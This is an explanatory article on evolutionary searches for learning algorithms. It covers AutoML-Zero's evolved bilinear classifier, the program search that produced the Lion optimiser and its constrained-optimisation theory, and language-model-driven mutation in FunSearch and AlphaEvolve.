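The lead on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The result also shows some meta-generalisation, because the images had at least 12 times as many inputs as the search tasks and three of the datasets were new.

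### How the best program works

Real and colleagues removed unnecessary lines from the evolved program, which left this:

```
def Setup():
    s4 = 0.0018                    # learning rate

def Predict():                     # v0 is the input
    v2 = v0 + v1                   # add noise
    v3 = v0 - v1                   # subtract noise
    v4 = dot(m0, v2)
    s1 = dot(v3, v4)               # prediction
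    m0 = s2 * m2                   # load accumulated weights

def Learn():                       # s0 is the correct answer
    s3 = s0 - s1                   # error
    m0 = outer(v3, v0)
    s2 = norm(m0)                  # approximate gradient size
    s5 = s3 / s2
    v5 = s5 * v3
    m0 = outer(v5, v2)             # normalised gradient
    m1 = m1 + m0                   # update weights
    m2 = m2 + m1                   # accumulate weights
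    m0 = s4 * m1                   # load current weights
    v1 = uniform(0.0024, 0.67)     # draw new noise
```

The program is not a neural network with layers. If $x$ is the input, $u$ the noise and $W$ the weight matrix, it calculates:

$$o = (x-u)^\top W\,(x+u)$$

This is called a bilinear form. Without the noise and with only two inputs, it equals $w_{11}x_1^2 + (w_{12}+w_{21})\,x_1x_2 + w_{22}x_2^2$. The prediction therefore depends on products of pairs of inputs, which a linear model can't use. Real and colleagues suspect that the noise prevents overfitting by making each training example slightly different every time.

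The update is the gradient for this model, scaled down. Let $p$ be the predicted probability, $y$ the correct answer and $\alpha$ the learning rate:

$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha\,\frac{(y-p)\,(x-u)(x+u)^\top}{\lVert (x-u)\,x^\top\rVert}$$

The denominator is roughly the size of the matrix in the numerator, so examples with large inputs don't cause larger changes than others. Real and colleagues describe the result as a gradient of length one. In the printed code, however, the denominator leaves out the error $y-p$, so the steps still get smaller as predictions improve.

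The program also keeps a sum of the weights from every training step and uses it for validation. People had already found that averaging weights over training often improves a model. A sum works as well as an average here because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class the program picks.

The program has no input that indicates whether it is training, so the switch between the two sets of weights depends on the order in which the functions run. `Predict` ends by loading the accumulated weights into `m0`. During training, `Learn` then replaces them with the current weights before the next prediction. During validation, `Learn` never runs, so the accumulated weights stay in place. Because a program can behave differently in training and validation, the fingerprints for detecting duplicates need both kinds of steps.

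Real and colleagues removed each feature in turn and retuned the constants. Validation accuracy fell by 0.16 percentage points without the noise, 1.20 without the normalisation, 1.46 without the bilinear form and 4.11 without the accumulated weights. The 4.11-point drop is more than twice the program's 1.84-point lead over the two-layer network, so the program would probably have scored below the network without accumulated weights. Each feature also improved simpler algorithms when they inserted it, so a network with weight averaging would have been a fairer comparison than the plain one.

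### Adapting to scarce data and short training

Real and colleagues also tested whether different tasks lead to different algorithms. They started from the rediscovered network, changed one condition of the tasks, and compared 30 searches with 30 controls.

In the first experiment, the programs trained on only 80 examples, using each one 100 times. In 8 of the 30 searches, evolution added random noise to the hidden units before the ReLU. This change never appeared in the controls, which had 800 examples. People use similar techniques to prevent overfitting when data is scarce.

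With 800 examples and only ten passes over them, all 30 searches found a way to lower the learning rate during training. Only 3 of 30 did so when training lasted 100 passes. One program began with a learning rate of 0.37 and ran this line after every example:

```
s2 = arctan(s2)
```

The arctangent of a small positive number is slightly smaller than the number. The learning rate falls to 0.354 after one example, about 0.12 after 100, and about 0.014 after all 8,000 training steps. Large early steps make fast progress, and small later ones let the weights settle.

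The third experiment used all ten classes of CIFAR-10 instead of two. In 24 of 30 searches, the evolved algorithm calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights, which never happened in the controls. Real and colleagues don't know why this helps. The controls matter in all three experiments because it is hard to tell a useful feature from an accident in a single evolved program.

### Limits of the system

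Programs that scored well on the small tasks did not always work on larger ones. Some calculated their learning rate from another quantity, such as the length of a vector, that happened to have a suitable value during the search. A vector of 16 ones has a length of 4, but a vector of 3,072 ones has a length of about 55, so on full-size images the learning rate would be far too high. Tuning the program's constants can't fix this, so Real and colleagues had to find these calculations by reading the code and replace them with tunable constants.

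The search space also excluded important techniques such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. Convolution would not have helped on the small tasks anyway, because each image was multiplied by a random matrix, which mixes all the pixels and destroys their layout. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics from many examples, was impossible because programs processed one example at a time. Programs also had no loops or callable functions, so evolution would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately.

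People still chose the operations, the types of memory, the division into three functions and the tasks. All the techniques in the best program closely resembled ones from earlier research. Real and colleagues wrote in July 2020 that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm.

### AutoRobotics-Zero and other successors

In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of program to control robots. Their system, AutoRobotics-Zero, has one function that fills the memory with evolved constants at the start of each trial and another that chooses an action at every step. It has no separate `Learn` function, and the program never receives a reward, so it can adapt only by detecting changes in its sensor readings and storing them in memory. Unlike AutoML-Zero, the system also lets evolution create up to six extra functions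 for the program to call.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking after all the motors in one leg failed at a random moment. The best evolved program had fewer than 40 lines and 608 parameters. It was the only controller that avoided falling whichever leg failed, though it struggled to move forward when the front left leg failed. An ordinary neural network with more than 2,500 parameters could handle only a failure of the back right leg, and an LSTM with more than 9,000 parameters could not handle any leg failing. Finding the best program took 20 repeats of the search, and only searches with the extra functions produced a program that could handle any broken leg.

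In a simpler test, controllers had to balance a pole on a moving cart while the slope of the track, the strength of the motor and the friction of the joint changed. Evolved programs did better than LSTMs when the changes were sudden, but the best LSTM did at least as well on every version of the task with gradual changes. One evolved program for gradual changes had only 11 variables. Kelly and colleagues showed that it generalises the PID controller, a standard engineering method that combines the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. These programs control particular machines, so the results don't show that evolution can find better general-purpose learning algorithms.

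In *AlphaEvolve*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2021) kept all three functions in a system for predicting stock returns. They started from a formula designed by an expert rather than an empty program, because they judged that finding complex models from scratch would take too much computation. They also replaced the fingerprints, because running every candidate on even a few examples took a lot of computation with 1,026 stocks. Their system instead deletes lines that can't affect the prediction and compares the remaining code. It is unrelated to the later language-model system of the same name.

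Starting from empty programs worked better on a problem with exact answers. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023) searched for short programs that calculate functions such as $2^x$ using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Evolution changed the structure of each program, and a separate numerical method fitted its constants. One program uses ten operations and is accurate to 14 significant figures, more than a million times as accurate as any previously known method of that length. Real and colleagues proved limits on the errors of their best programs, whereas the evidence for an evolved learning algorithm comes from the tasks on which people have tested it.

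Later searches for learning algorithms changed either the starting program or the way programs were mutated. Chen and colleagues used regularised evolution to find Lion, but started the search from AdamW. *RecRSI* (2026) traces a line of work from AutoML-Zero to systems such as FunSearch, in which a language model writes the new programs.

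## How program search found the Lion optimiser

AutoML-Zero evolved whole learning algorithms from empty programs, but only for very small tasks. Chen and colleagues wanted an optimiser that would work on large models, so they fixed the model, the loss and the calculation of gradients, and let evolution change only the optimiser, starting from AdamW. The search produced Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". Google has used it in production, for example to predict clicks on search ads.

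### Starting from AdamW

A candidate is a function called `train`, which the training loop calls at every step:

```
v1 = v2 = 0
for each training step:
    g = gradient of the loss for this batch
    update, v1, v2 = train(w, g, v1, v2, lr)
    w = w - update
```

The function receives the weights `w`, the gradient `g` and the current value of a learning rate schedule, `lr`. It can also update two variables that carry information from one step to the next. AdamW uses these for its two running averages, but a candidate can store anything in them, which Neural Optimizer Search did not allow. Because there are only two, no candidate needs more memory for them than AdamW does.

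Each line of a program applies one of 45 functions, most of them from NumPy, a widely used Python library for arrays of numbers. A variable can hold all of a network's weights, whatever their shapes, so the same short program can train a tiny model or a huge one. One of the functions is linear interpolation, which updates a running average in a single line:

$$\text{interp}(x, y, a) = (1-a)\,x + a\,y$$

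Without $\epsilon$ and the early corrections, and with some lines combined to save space, the starting program was:

```
def train(w, g, m, v, lr):
    m = interp(g, m, 0.9)              # average gradient
    v = interp(square(g), v, 0.999)    # average squared gradient
    update = m / sqrt(v)
    update = update + 0.01 * w         # weight decay
    update = 0.001 * lr * update
    return update, m, v
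```

A mutation inserts a random line, deletes a line or changes one argument. If the argument is a constant, the mutation can multiply it by a random factor, usually between a half and two. Like AutoML-Zero, the search uses regularised evolution, here with a population of 1,000 programs. Chen and colleagues also tried allowing loops, conditions and new functions, but these did not improve the results.

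The functions still bias the search towards optimisers that resemble existing ones. They work on individual numbers or on whole arrays treated as vectors, and they don't include matrix multiplication. The search therefore could not have found Muon, which needs matrix multiplication for its orthogonalisation step.

The evaluator scored each program by using it to train a small Transformer. The image task used a three-layer model and a tenth of ImageNet, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The language task used a two-layer model and 20,000 training steps.

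### Abstract execution

AutoML-Zero could test thousands of programs per second on one processor core, but a single evaluation in the search that found Lion could take 20 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore checked every program before running it. This check, called abstract execution, goes through the program's lines in order but replaces the actual numbers with simpler information.

To find errors, the search tracks only the type and shape of each variable. For example, the line `m = interp(g, m, w)` is invalid because the last argument must be a single number and `w` holds all the weights. When a mutation produces an invalid program, the search mutates the parent again until it gets a valid one. In early experiments without this check, there were so many invalid programs that the search made no progress.

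To find duplicate programs, abstract execution assigns a code, called a hash, to every input and function. It calculates the hash of each result from the hashes of the function and its arguments. If a new program's outputs have the same hashes as an earlier program's, the search reuses the earlier score from a cache. AutoML-Zero's fingerprints required running each program on a few examples, but these hashes need no data. They miss some duplicates because they depend on how a program calculates its result. For example, `m / sqrt(m * m)` and `sign(m)` get different hashes, although both give the sign of `m`.

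Abstract execution finds redundant lines by recording which lines each variable depends on. The evaluator can skip any line that none of the three outputs depends on. Redundant lines stay in the population, however, because a mutation changes only one line, and a larger improvement may need several new lines that have no effect until the last one connects them to the output.

By the end of five runs of 300,000 programs each, about 70% of the lines were redundant, and the cache already held a score for about 89% of new programs. Skipping redundant lines made programs about three times shorter, and the cache cut the computation needed for the search about tenfold.

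### Restarts and total cost

Each run used 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips for about 72 hours. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The final fitness varied widely between runs, so Chen and colleagues started five separate runs from AdamW. They then added another round of search from the best program found, because progress slowed after about 300,000 programs and restarting this way raised the fitness further.

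The search took about 3,000 TPU-days in total, or 100 TPU-months. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, though possibly on a different generation of chip. The whole Lion project must have used more than 3,000 TPU-days, since Chen and colleagues also report on meta-overfitting in 50 runs, and a single full run takes about 300 TPU-days.

### Meta-overfitting and funnel selection

To measure meta-overfitting, Chen and colleagues tested programs from different stages of a run on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, performance on the larger task peaked after about 15% of the search, then fell while fitness on the proxy kept rising. In another, it peaked higher, after about 90% of the search. About half of the 50 runs meta-overfitted early, and the rest at various later points. Runs that meta-overfitted later tended to produce better optimisers for the larger task.

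The fittest program in a run is therefore often the wrong one to keep. Chen and colleagues collected many promising programs and put them through funnel selection, a series of tests on larger and larger tasks. For example, a program might need to beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy before being tested on one 100 times the size. Suppose 100 programs look promising and one proxy run takes one unit of compute. Testing them all at the largest size would take 10,000 units. If ten programs pass the middle test, the funnel takes 1,000 units for the middle stage and 1,000 for the last.

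Chen and colleagues made the final choice themselves, picking Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its performance. Short searches tended to find simple variants of AdamW instead. Proxies with less data, as in AutoML-Zero, tended to produce programs with stronger protection against overfitting.

### From the raw program to Lion

The winning program had 21 lines. In the listing below, the constants are rounded and the comments show what happened to each line:

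```
def train(w, g, m, v, lr):
    g = clip(g, lr)            # removed by people
    m = clip(m, lr)            # removed automatically
    v845 = sqrt(0.627)         # removed automatically
    v968 = sign(v)             # removed automatically
    v968 = v - v               # removed automatically
    g = arcsin(g)              # removed by people
    m = interp(g, v, 0.9)      # kept
    v1 = m * m                 # became part of sign
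    v = interp(g, m, 1.109)    # kept, constant changed
    v845 = tanh(v845)          # removed automatically
    lr = lr * 0.000217         # kept as learning rate
    update = m * lr            # kept
    v1 = sqrt(v1)              # became part of sign
    update = update / v1       # became part of sign
    wd = lr * 0.46             # kept as weight decay
    v1 = square(v1)            # removed automatically
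    wd = wd * w                # kept
    m = cosh(update)           # removed by people
    lr = tan(1.457)            # removed automatically
    update = update + wd       # kept
    lr = cos(v845)             # removed automatically
    return update, m, v
```

Abstract execution removed eight lines that can't affect the output. For instance, `m = clip(m, lr)` has no effect because a later line overwrites `m` before anything reads it. The last two changes to `lr` also have no effect because they come after the program has finished using it.

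Chen and colleagues removed three more lines by hand. One was `m = cosh(update)`. The automatic check covers only one step at a time, and it kept this line because `m` is an output that the training loop passes to the next step. But the next step overwrites `m` without using the old value, so removing the line changes nothing.

The other two removals did change the algorithm. The `clip` line shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds `lr`, and the `arcsin` line enlarges the gradient's entries, though only slightly when they are small (the arcsine of 0.1 is 0.1002). Chen and colleagues removed both lines because they saw no loss of quality without them.

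They also recognised that three of the remaining lines compute the sign function. The program squares `m`, takes the square root and divides `m` by the result. If `m` is $-0.02$, this gives $-0.02 / 0.02 = -1$. The search could have called `sign` directly, and one of the redundant lines does so. The three lines evidently evolved from AdamW's division by $\sqrt{v}$, with the square of `m` replacing the average squared gradient.

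Finally, the program needs only one stored variable. It returns both `m` and `v`, but only `v` carries information to the next step. Lion stores this variable as the momentum.

### The momentum constants

The two `interp` lines together update the stored momentum. With $a$ as the constant in the first line and $b$ as the constant in the second, they give:

$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,g + b\,\big[(1-a)\,g + a\,v\big] = (1-ab)\,g + ab\,v$$

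This is an ordinary running average with the constant $ab$. The value of $b$ is above 1, which looks odd in an average, but only the product matters for the memory. A running average with constant $c$ remembers roughly the last $1/(1-c)$ gradients, so small differences near 1 have a large effect:

| Source of the constants | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw program | 0.9000 | 1.1091 | 0.998 | 560 steps |
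| Published simplified program | 0.899 | 1.109 | 0.997 | 330 steps |
| Rounded for Lion | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 100 steps |

The raw value of $a$ is 0.8999999761581421, which is 0.9 stored as a 32-bit number. It is apparently AdamW's original constant, which evolution never changed. In their simplified program, Chen and colleagues lowered it to 0.899 and rounded $b$ to 1.1, which together shortened the memory to less than a fifth of its length in the raw program. Lion's default of 0.99 is therefore partly a human choice. For language models they shortened the memory further by using 0.98, and they report that lowering this constant makes training more stable.

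### The final rule

For a parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$, Lion calculates:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

The defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. As in AdamW, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by exactly $\alpha$ at each step, and the gradients determine only the direction.

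The two constants allow Lion to react quickly to new gradients while keeping a long memory of past ones. Suppose the stored momentum is $-1$ and a gradient of $+12$ arrives. Then $c_t = 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 12 = 0.3$, so the update changes direction at once. The stored momentum moves only to $0.99 \times (-1) + 0.01 \times 12 = -0.87$. If both constants were 0.99, the update would have kept its old direction.

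Chen and colleagues tested this arrangement by training image models with a single constant instead. On the Transformer ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy was 80.77% with Lion, 80.12% with AdamW, and 79.54% and 79.90% with the two single-constant versions. These versions kept the sign function but did worse than AdamW, so Lion's advantage in this test depended on how it tracks momentum.

Earlier optimisers had also used the sign function. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey of optimisers, groups Lion with other methods that take the sign of the gradient or of its running average. The closest earlier method is signSGD, designed mainly to reduce communication between machines during training.

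Lion stores one extra number per parameter, while AdamW stores two. In one set-up, training ViT-B/16 required at least 16 TPU v4 chips with AdamW and eight with Lion. Lion also completed 2% to 15% more steps per second than AdamW or Adafactor.

Lion needs different settings from AdamW. Its updates are usually larger, so in most of their experiments Chen and colleagues used learning rates three to ten times smaller than AdamW's, with stronger weight decay to compensate. *PowerStep* (2026) found that Lion performed nearly as well as AdamW on two language models at the recommended lower rate, but became unstable at AdamW's rate.

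### Where Lion helped and where it did not

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and the standard optimiser on each task. The table gives some of their results. In the BASIC-L row, the model classifies ImageNet pictures without having trained on ImageNet's labels. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so a lower score is better.

| Task | Standard optimiser | Lion |
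|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 75.48% (AdamW) | 77.44% |
| The same, with strong data augmentation | 80.12% (AdamW) | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.34% (AdamW) | 76.45% |
| BASIC-L, image and text model | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Image generation, FID | 4.7 (AdamW) | 4.1 |
| 7.5-billion-parameter language model, average of 21 tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

The BASIC-L score was two percentage points above the previous best result. In image generation, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. The largest savings came in pre-training on JFT, Google's internal collection of labelled images. A model trained there with Lion matched a model twice its size trained with AdamW, using between a fifth and a third of the computation, depending on the test.

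The gains were much smaller elsewhere. ResNet-50, which uses convolutions instead of a Transformer, hardly benefited. Strong data augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images, reduced the advantage on ViT-B/16 from about two points to 0.65. A base model for generating images from text showed no clear improvement.

Results for language models depended on the dataset. On two smaller text collections, Lion reached AdamW's performance up to twice as fast. But when Chen and colleagues trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, they saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor. Lion had slightly higher average scores on later tasks, but the researchers consider perplexity arguably more reliable. They suggest that optimisers differ less when datasets are very large and of high quality.

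Batch size, the number of examples used to calculate each gradient, also affects how Lion compares with AdamW. On ViT-B/16, AdamW worked best with batches of 256 and Lion with batches of 4,096. With batches of 32,000, Lion reached 77.9% accuracy and AdamW 75.4%. Chen and colleagues expect Lion to have no advantage with batches smaller than 64.

The proxy tasks may partly explain this pattern. Evolution scored programs only on Transformers, and Lion's clearest gains in image classification were also on Transformers.

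### A limit on every weight

Lion came out of a program search, with no theory behind it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) later showed, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, that Lion with weight decay $\lambda$ minimises the loss while keeping every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

A way of rewriting the update makes the limit easy to see. Sfyraki and Wang (2025), in *Lions and Muons*, showed that Lion is a version of Frank–Wolfe, a classical method for optimisation within limits. Each step takes a weighted average of the old weight and one end of the allowed range:

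$$\theta_t = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \alpha\lambda\left(-\frac{\text{sign}(c_t)}{\lambda}\right)$$

An average of two numbers inside a range is also inside it, as long as $\alpha\lambda$ is at most 1. Take $\lambda = 10$, which gives a limit of 0.1, and a learning rate of 0.001, so that $\alpha\lambda = 0.01$. If a weight is at 0.095 and the gradients push it upwards, the next value is:

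$$0.99 \times 0.095 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.09505$$

Without weight decay it would have risen to 0.096. At 0.1, the upward push and the decay cancel, so the weight does not change. A weight that starts outside the range, at 0.2, moves back to 0.199 even if the gradients push it outwards. Its distance from the limit shrinks by at least 1% per step.

Chen, Liu and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, weights outside the range move towards it exponentially fast. In the second, once the weights are inside, a quantity that combines the loss with the momentum can only fall, until training reaches a point where it can't improve the loss within the range. They proved this exactly for infinitely small steps, and proved a weaker version for real steps, with an error that shrinks with the learning rate.

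They trained a small image network with $\lambda = 10$, and all its weights were within the limit of 0.1 after about 200 steps. They also tested Lion on the function $(x_1 - 1.5)^2 + x_2^2$, which is lowest at $x_1 = 1.5$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the lowest point. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the limit is about 0.67, and the lowest loss it can reach is about 0.69.

The effect of weight decay on a real model therefore depends on whether the limit excludes good solutions. The search paper used $\lambda = 10$ for one image model, which confines every weight to within 0.1 of zero. For its 7.5-billion-parameter language model it used $\lambda = 0.01$, and the resulting limit of 100 is probably too high to matter.

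The theory also covers versions of Lion that replace the sign with another suitable function, which solve problems with different limits. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies this approach to Muon, where the limit is on the strengths of a weight matrix, the values in $\Sigma$, instead of on its separate entries. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared several replacements for the sign function. The sign worked best on an image Transformer and on the language model GPT-2, but on ResNet-50 the order was reversed. They note that this is consistent with Lion having been found by a search that used Transformers.

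None of this proves that Lion trains models better than AdamW. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of why it might. Gradients in language models occasionally take extreme values, and the sign function stops these from causing extreme steps. Yu and Tao's team proved that Lion makes steady progress under such noise, and they report that its advantage shrinks on image tasks, where the noise is milder. But they obtained the same rate of progress for the version with one constant, so their result can't explain why two constants worked better in the search paper's tests.

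### A second search that found the sign

Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, ran a much smaller evolutionary search and also ended up with a sign-based update. Each candidate was a weighted sum of one to four terms from a list of seven, together with constants and a learning rate schedule. The search evolved 50 candidates for 50 generations and took about 13 hours on one GPU. It scored them on three image tasks, training each network for 500 steps. The best candidate was:

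$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(0.73\,\text{sign}(g) + 3.63\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}\right)$$

The second term is Adam's update without the early corrections. In a final comparison over 1,000 training steps, this optimiser scored 0.895 and Adam scored 0.872. The score is the test accuracy plus a small bonus for low training loss. Marfinetz argues that the search discovered sign-based updates independently of Lion, and calls this "convergent evidence" that they are effective.

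The evidence is weak, because $\text{sign}(g)$ was one of the seven terms on the list. If a candidate's four terms were drawn at random from the list, with equal chances, 46% of candidates would contain it. Another term, $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$, nearly equals $\text{sign}(g)$, and 74% of random candidates would contain at least one of the two.

Selection favoured the sign. By the last generation of Marfinetz's only run, $\text{sign}(g)$ appeared 102 times in the population and Adam's term 88 times, while most other terms had nearly disappeared. But the winner contained two copies each of $\text{sign}(g)$ and Adam's term, so we would expect about these counts if most of the 50 candidates had descended from one successful ancestor.

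It is also unclear how much the sign term contributed. When Adam's ratio is close to 1, the sign supplies only about a sixth of the update. The winner also had its own schedule and different constants from Adam, and Marfinetz did not test it with the sign term removed. The fitness scores included test accuracy, so the final comparison on the same three datasets was not independent of the search. The comparison did not include Lion.

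Lion's own search is slightly better evidence, because evolution assembled a sign from other operations instead of picking it from a short list. But both searches began close to the answer they found. They included Adam or AdamW at the start, and Adam becomes plain sign descent when both of its averaging constants are zero (*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, 2026). PowerSign and AddSign aren't conclusive either, because Neural Optimizer Search had the signs of the gradient and the momentum on its list of operands.

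A stronger test would repeat the search many times both with and without sign operations available, then compare the best optimisers on new tasks. The controls in AutoML-Zero served a similar purpose.

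## How language models replaced random mutation

The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed code at random, so they used small special-purpose languages in which a random edit had some chance of leaving a working program. Most edits were still useless. A large language model trained on human-written code can edit an ordinary Python program instead. It takes a working program, often with its score, and writes a changed version that usually runs and usually has some purpose. From 2022, researchers used such models for the mutation step and kept the rest of the evolutionary cycle.

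### Repairing several bugs at once

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared the two kinds of mutation on a very small program. The correct version adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two:

```
def parity(b1, b2, b3, b4):
    return (b1 + b2 + b3 + b4) % 2
```

*Evolution through Large Models* tested how often a single mutation could repair a short program with up to five bugs. The program computes the parity of four bits. The first four bugs each misnamed a variable in the sum, and the fifth changed the modulus from 2 to 3. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. A language model with only 300 million parameters could fix all five. Its success rate dropped only at the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

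If a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of making one particular repair, it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making five at once. Evolution can't easily make the repairs one at a time either, because a program with one misnamed variable still crashes and scores no higher than a program with four.

Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained on changes that programmers had saved on GitHub, each with a short message describing its purpose. Given a file and a message, the model predicts the change, so researchers can specify a type of mutation in words. They used three messages, one of which asked for a small change to the main function. They evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots, a task absent from the model's training data. From one mediocre hand-written example, the search produced hundreds of thousands of programs for robots that could walk. Its outer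 loop, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell, so a weak but unusual design can survive and lead to something better.

### Showing the model scores

A general language model can also mutate code by following examples in its prompt. In *EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023), each prompt contained the code of two neural networks, with each network's size and accuracy written above its code. The prompt ended with a target size (90% of the smaller network's) and a target accuracy (102% of the better network's). A model with 62 billion parameters completed the prompt with the code for a new network, combining mutation and crossover in one step.

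Each search generated 1,600 candidates over ten rounds. Fitness was the negative product of a network's size and its error, and the evaluator rejected networks with very high error because a tiny, useless network could otherwise score well. Between rounds, Chen, Dohan and So also adjusted a short sequence of artificial tokens in front of the prompt, using the new candidates as training data. Prompting without evolution did not work, but the full search found networks that beat the best previous design on 21 of 30 tasks in a benchmark of classical algorithms such as sorting.

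This was architecture search, and the main experiments on the smaller dataset still used AdamW to train every network. But earlier architecture searches needed a hand-made list of components, while this one could use anything the language model could write in Python.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used the same idea to find new mathematical results. Their system, FunSearch, evolves one function inside a fixed program. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. These are sets of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors add up to zero, where 3 counts as 0. The aim is to find the largest such set. The fixed program adds vectors one at a time, in an order that the evolved function decides:

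```
def solve(n):
    cap = []
    for v in vectors, highest priority(v, n) first:
        if adding v breaks no rule:
            add v to cap
    return cap

def priority(v, n):        # only this function evolves
    return 0.0
```

The starting function gives every vector the same priority. If ties go to the vector that comes first in numerical order, this procedure finds the 256 vectors in eight dimensions that contain only 0s and 1s. FunSearch evolved a function that finds 512, more than anyone had found before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

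Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` in order of score, followed by the first line of `priority_v2`, which the model completes. FunSearch divides the programs into ten separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. On each island, it groups programs that have the same scores on every test input, then favours high-scoring groups and the shorter programs within them.

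The paper's supplement compares FunSearch with random mutation on a related problem whose full solution has 3,003 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues modelled the mutations on those in the search that found Lion, and adjusted them to try to make FunSearch's best programs reachable. After more than 50 million programs, all five runs with random mutation were at least 240 vectors short. FunSearch found the full solution in two of five runs, with about two million programs. Random mutation still did better than the researchers had expected, which they attribute to the fixed program and the evolutionary loop.

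They estimate that two million programs cost $800 to $1,400 with a small open model, or less than a tenth of a cent each.

### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch typically evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed millions of samples. Its successor AlphaEvolve works on files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and thousands of samples are enough. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*, describe a loop with these steps:

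```
parent, examples = choose programs from the database
prompt = parent + examples + scores + instructions
edit   = language model's reply to the prompt
child  = parent with the edit applied
scores = evaluator's results for child
store child and scores in the database
```

The user first puts special comments before and after the parts of the code that may change. The marked code must run, but it can be as simple as a function that returns a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, which returns one or more scores.

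AlphaEvolve's prompt contains the parent program, several earlier programs and their scores. Users can add equations, instructions or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording at random and have the model write extra instructions for the prompt, which evolve in a separate database.

The model replies with pairs of code blocks. The first block in each pair must match a piece of the parent exactly, and the second replaces it. In an example about training an image classifier, one pair is:

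```
find:     return optax.adam(learning_rate)
replace:  return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

For short programs, the model can rewrite the whole block instead. AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Flash model generated a wide range of ideas, while the more capable Pro model produced fewer but better suggestions.

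Programs go through a series of increasingly difficult tests, much like the funnel that selected Lion, and weak programs drop out early. This makes it practical to use about 100 hours of computing time on a promising candidate. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island populations. It has to reuse good programs often enough to improve them, without filling up with copies of one program. Scoring programs on several measures also helps keep them diverse. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one measure. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

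They tested parts of the system by removing or restricting them one at a time. On a matrix problem, results got worse without evolution, without background information in the prompt, without the evolving instructions, with only a small model, and when only the loss function could change. On a geometry problem, they tested only the removal of evolution and of background information, and both made results worse. Each curve is an average of three runs. In the version without evolution, the model received the original program every time instead of an improved one.

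### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

An evaluator can sometimes check a result exactly, as it can in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

Call the 16 entries of the first matrix $a_i$, those of the second $b_j$ and those of the product $c_k$. A method of this kind has the form:

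$$m_r = \Big(\sum_i u_{ri}\,a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{rj}\,b_j\Big) \qquad c_k = \sum_{r=1}^{48} w_{rk}\,m_r$$

Only the 48 products $m_r$ count as multiplications, because the constants $u$, $v$ and $w$ are fixed in advance. The method is correct if, for every choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$, the sum of $u_{ri}v_{rj}w_{rk}$ over all 48 products is 1 when $a_ib_j$ belongs in $c_k$ and 0 otherwise. That gives $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations. The evaluator rounds the constants to integers or half-integers, so a computer can check the equations exactly.

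AlphaEvolve evolved a program to find the constants by gradient descent instead of writing them itself. It started from a standard version that used Adam. After 15 mutations, the program used AdamW, added random noise and penalised constants that were far from whole or half numbers.

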